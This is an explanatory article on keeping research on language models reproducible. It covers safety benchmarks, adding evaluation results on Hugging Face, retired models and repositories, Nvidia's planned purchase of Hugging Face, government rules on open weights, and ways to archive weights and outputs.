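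Adding a safety leaderboard would be difficult because safety tests often disagree. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran five sets of safety tests on 26 small models and got inconsistent rankings. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that rankings were stable for the safest and least safe models, but that the rankings of fine-tuned models changed a lot depending on the set-up. A safety leaderboard could therefore help people avoid the least safe models, but small differences in the middle of the ranking would mean little. It might also help someone find the most compliant model, although such models are already easy to find on the Hub.

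### Example: adding a GPQA score to Qwen3.8-27B

Suppose an outside team runs Qwen3.8-27B once on GPQA Diamond and gets 175 of the 198 questions right, or 88.4%. The margin of error is about 4.5 points, so the result is consistent with the 89.2% that Qwen reports. The team opens a pull request on Qwen's repository that adds a file called .eval_results/gpqa_diamond.yaml:

```
- dataset:
    id: Idavidrein/gpqa
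    task_id: gpqa_diamond
    revision: [full hash of the dataset revision]
  value: 88.4
  date: "2026-12-01"
  source:
    url: [address of the Every Eval Ever record]
    name: Full record and logs
    user: example-lab
  notes: "Model revision [full 40-character hash]; 16-bit;
    vLLM; temperature 1.0; highest reasoning effort;
    one run, 175/198 correct, 95% margin 4.5 points"
```

The team should check whether other scores on the leaderboard are percentages or fractions. Hugging Face's instructions use 20.90 in an example for Humanity's Last Exam and 0.412 in one for GPQA, so 88.4 could be in the wrong format. The entry has no verification token because the team used its own GPU. It will have a "community" badge while the pull request is open, and its "source" badge will link to the full record.

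If the team also found that the model complied with 14 of 100 harmful requests, the team could publish that result in a separate Every Eval Ever record. The record should name the set of requests and the judge, give the same model revision, and state that a lower score is better. The team could then start a discussion on the model's page linking to the record, so that visitors might find it.

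## Keeping a study repeatable when models or access change

Another team can repeat a study only if it can still get the model, which is often impossible with closed models. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of the 20,575 that used a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that the company had since marked for retirement, and 34.3% relied on one it had already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every model they used from these companies had been shut down. Only 14% of model mentions gave an exact version, so the researchers often had to match a family name such as "GPT-4" to official retirement dates, and they may have misclassified some papers.

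A provider can retire a model before a paper that relies on it comes out. Of 172 biomedical papers that cited Claude Sonnet 3.5, a third appeared after Anthropic had retired it, according to *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026). Among mentions of models with a known retirement date, the average gap between publication and retirement was about 18 months.

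Downloaded weights don't expire, but a study that reaches an open-weight model through a provider can lose access when the provider withdraws it. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured how consistently eight open models on one commercial service described the structure of a prompt. Within ten weeks the service had withdrawn four of them. Another team could run a similar test on downloaded weights, but not with the service's software and settings. The study left out DeepSeek-V3.1, which had failed in all 27 logged attempts. Sarkar suspects that the study's time limit was too short, but can't check because the service has retired that model too.

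### Deleted, renamed and hidden repositories

The owner of a repository on the Hub can delete, rename or transfer it, or make it private. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* explains that anyone else who visits a private repository gets a "404 - Repo not found" error. A deleted repository also gives a 404, so an outsider can't tell whether the files still exist. A transferred repository usually stays reachable through a redirect.

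Measured rates of repository loss are low. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) rechecked 52,227 repositories and found that 95 (0.2%) had become inaccessible. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) reports that an attempt to copy 63,182 repositories over two days in August 2022 failed for 186 (0.3%), probably because their owners were renaming them at the time.

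Neither figure is an annual rate, and the period matters. If 0.2% of repositories disappeared every year, a study's model would have a 1% chance of being gone after five years, compared with 11% if 0.2% disappeared every month. The two studies also counted all kinds of repositories, and the models used in published papers may be more or less likely to last.

Hosts sometimes remove many models at once. After changing its policy, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 that recreated the likenesses of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. There were good reasons to delete them, but anyone studying such models lost access to the originals. Two researchers at the University of Zurich had kept a list of the models' names, old addresses and SHA256 checksums. Anyone with the checksums can recognise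 a copy uploaded elsewhere under a name like "Test model".

### Weights that come late or never

Some developers announce an open-weight model before they publish its weights. Moonshot met its deadlines for Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, but others have been slower. Mozilla's September 2026 comparison of leading models needed a separate category for weights that developers had promised but not released. A team that needs to look inside a model shouldn't schedule its experiments around such a promise. It can write and debug its code on an older model from the same family, then switch if the new weights are released.

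Developers can also stop releasing the weights of their best models. Alibaba released the weights of its largest Qwen3.8 model but launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights. Meta has published Muse Glimmer but keeps its most capable model, Muse Wonder, closed. Studies of the older models can continue, but researchers can no longer compare the internals of each new flagship with those of the last one.

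A new version may also have stricter licence terms, as Kimi K3 did after K2. The new licence normally applies only to the new model, so a team can keep using K2 under the old terms. To extend the study to K3, it has to read the new licence.

### Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face

A change of owner could affect all the many studies that depend on the Hub. In September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promises that the Hub will remain open to models from every developer. He also promises that users will be able to choose their own software, cloud company and hardware, and won't need Nvidia chips.

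These promises are about choice. The announcement contains no commitment to keep existing repositories and their old revisions online, or to keep downloads free, and a replication needs both. Nvidia could keep all its promises and still save money by deleting models that hardly anyone downloads. Most repositories on the Hub are rarely downloaded, probably including many models made for a single paper.

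The purchase would also create a conflict of interest. By its own count, Nvidia contributes more open models and data to the Hub than anyone else. It would own the Hub's download records, and the search results and rankings in which its models compete with other companies' models.

In an inquiry into the deal's effect on competition, the US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. 华尔街见闻 adds that the department is also reviewing Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules jobs on supercomputers. AI specialists worried that they might lose open access to the software, and Nvidia promised to preserve that access. How well Nvidia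 keeps its promise would be useful evidence of how it might treat Hugging Face. The inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit.

As of 4 December 2026, Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face needed regulators' approval, and the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*. Researchers therefore have some months to copy what they need under the current arrangements.

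### The EU's partial exemption for open-source models

Governments can also affect which weights developers publish. Under the EU's AI Act, most developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts open-source models from only the first two duties.

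To qualify, a model must have downloadable weights and a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that allow only research, or that set limits on the number of users. MIT and Apache 2.0 should pass, while the Llama licences, and probably the Kimi K3 License, would not.

The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. A common estimate is six operations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so a model of this design would cross the line after about 34 trillion tokens of training:

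6 × 49 billion × 34 trillion ≈ 10²⁵

The exemption therefore helps developers of smaller models most. These duties rarely apply to researchers who fine-tune a model, because under the guidelines someone who modifies a model normally counts as the developer of a new one only if the changes take more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

### American and Chinese restrictions

In the US, the debate has been about Chinese models. The government considered a ban in summer 2026 but decided against it, as Mozilla notes. It did restrict its own agencies. A Department of Homeland Security order from late July became public only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.

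A U.S. Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order tells 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, including other companies' applications built on DeepSeek's technology. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports no public sign that any agency had been using DeepSeek in its working systems. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far. The order does not cover private or personal use (Udinmwen, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026), so university researchers can still download the models. Scientists at a covered agency should ask its lawyers before testing one.

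The stated reason for the order is that sensitive federal data might reach China. DeepSeek's app and API send prompts to the company, so the worry is sensible there, but it is a weak reason to avoid running downloaded weights on a computer with no internet connection. An agency might still avoid the weights for other reasons, such as possible hidden behavior in the model.

In October 2026, China also proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The draft was open for public comment that month. If the final rules treat a general-purpose model as such a tool and count publishing its weights as an export, the developers of the strongest open-weight models might have to remove more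 of their models' hacking ability or keep the weights in China.

Closed models are more exposed to sudden government action than open-weight models. Dong and colleagues mention that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026. Such a suspension can stop a study immediately, whereas a new rule about weights leaves existing copies working, though it could make some of them illegal to share.

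### Should governments restrict open weights?

The best argument for restriction is that publishing weights is irreversible, so the developer can't block an abusive user or repair a safeguard afterwards. This matters more as models get better at hacking. Moonshot accepts part of the argument, since it aims not to release the weights of any model that is better at hacking than the best existing models.

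On the other side, Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations find and fix flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Nvidia's Huang argues more broadly that open weights let universities, start-ups and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model from scratch. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, because people who run their own models need chips, but his point about universities is clearly true of research on models' internals.

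The disagreement is partly about whom a restriction would stop. If no comparable model is available, withholding a model's weights can keep a capability from attackers everywhere. Once the weights are public, a national ban mostly restricts people who obey the law. An American ban on Kimi K3.1 Pro would make it hard for university researchers to check official claims about the model, while criminals abroad could keep using it. Restricting a particular model before release because it did badly in testing is therefore easier to defend than banning models based on the developer's nationality. Any such rule should let qualified researchers keep working on models that are already public.

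### Keeping the weights

Researchers can protect a study against most of these changes by keeping their own copy of the model. They should save the exact files they tested, with the licence and checksums, rather than a version converted to another format. They also need to save the software, because a future version of the inference engine may not load an old model. The easiest way to save it is usually in a container image, which packages the engine with the libraries it needs.

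The storage needed is large but manageable. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits. Kimi K3 would need almost three times as much. A 2-terabyte copy takes about four and a half hours to download at a steady gigabit per second, or nearly two days at 100 megabits per second. Two hard drives in different buildings are enough for a basic backup, and they cost far less than the server needed to run the model.

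Copying a repository's Git history does not back up the weights. The 2022 snapshot of 63,182 repositories takes up only about 20 gigabytes compressed, or a third of a megabyte per repository, so for most models it can hold only the small text files that point to the weights. Anyone restoring a model from that archive would still need to get the weights from the Hub.

Other teams need a copy they can access, so it's worth depositing the model in a second public archive if the licence allows it. MIT and Apache 2.0 do, and many custom licences do if their terms are included with the files. Size limits may also be a problem. Zenodo, which CERN runs for researchers, accepts 50 gigabytes per record by default, slightly less than a 16-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B needs. Adapters, test results and lists of checksums fit easily. For larger models, a university's data service or a second model-hosting site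 is more realistic.

A team that publishes its own fine-tuned model on the Hub can give it a DOI, the kind of permanent identifier that journals use. The team then can't delete, rename or hide the repository without help from Hugging Face's staff. Laufer and colleagues found that only a small share of models have a DOI. Those models had 29 times as many downloads as the rest, though this is probably because well-known developers are more likely to request one. A DOI doesn't preserve the model if the Hub closes, so it doesn't replace a second copy stored elsewhere.

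### Choosing models that are likely to last

When two models suit a study equally well, the one more likely to stay available is the better choice. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) are a good example. In August 2026, Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes, enough for about a thousand 16-bit copies of a trillion-parameter model. The Hub's usual rate limits no longer apply to Ai2's files. These changes make it easier for Ai2 to keep its training data and intermediate checkpoints online, and for others to copy them.

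However, the announcement does not commit to keeping the files for any minimum period. OLMo's Apache 2.0 licence offers stronger protection because it allows anyone to publish another copy if Ai2 or Hugging Face stops distributing the model. By contrast, nobody outside Alibaba can preserve Qwen4-Max.

### Saving the answers as well

Saved outputs let other people check much of a study even after the model is no longer available. Sarkar kept 293 of the models' raw responses and later used the study's records to re-examine seven of its claims and assumptions without rerunning any model. Only one was still strongly supported. For example, an equally reasonable way of combining repeated tests changed the results for four of the eight models, which nobody could have found from the published averages alone.

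Dong and colleagues propose that every paper that uses a hosted model include a plan for when the host retires the model. Authors can release the raw outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report its score, or state that exact replication will be impossible. They should also record the host, any announced retirement date, and the number and approximate cost of the requests.

The substitute works best if the team tests it at the same time as the main model. Suppose a team asks a closed model and a saved copy of Qwen3.8-27B the same 200 harmful questions, and the Qwen copy refuses 150 of them. Three years later, the closed model is gone, and a new team starts by rerunning the questions on the Qwen copy. If it refuses about 150 again, the new team has probably reproduced the prompts and scoring correctly and can compare a current model with the old results. If it refuses only 90, something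 in the set-up has changed, and the team should find out what before drawing conclusions about newer models.
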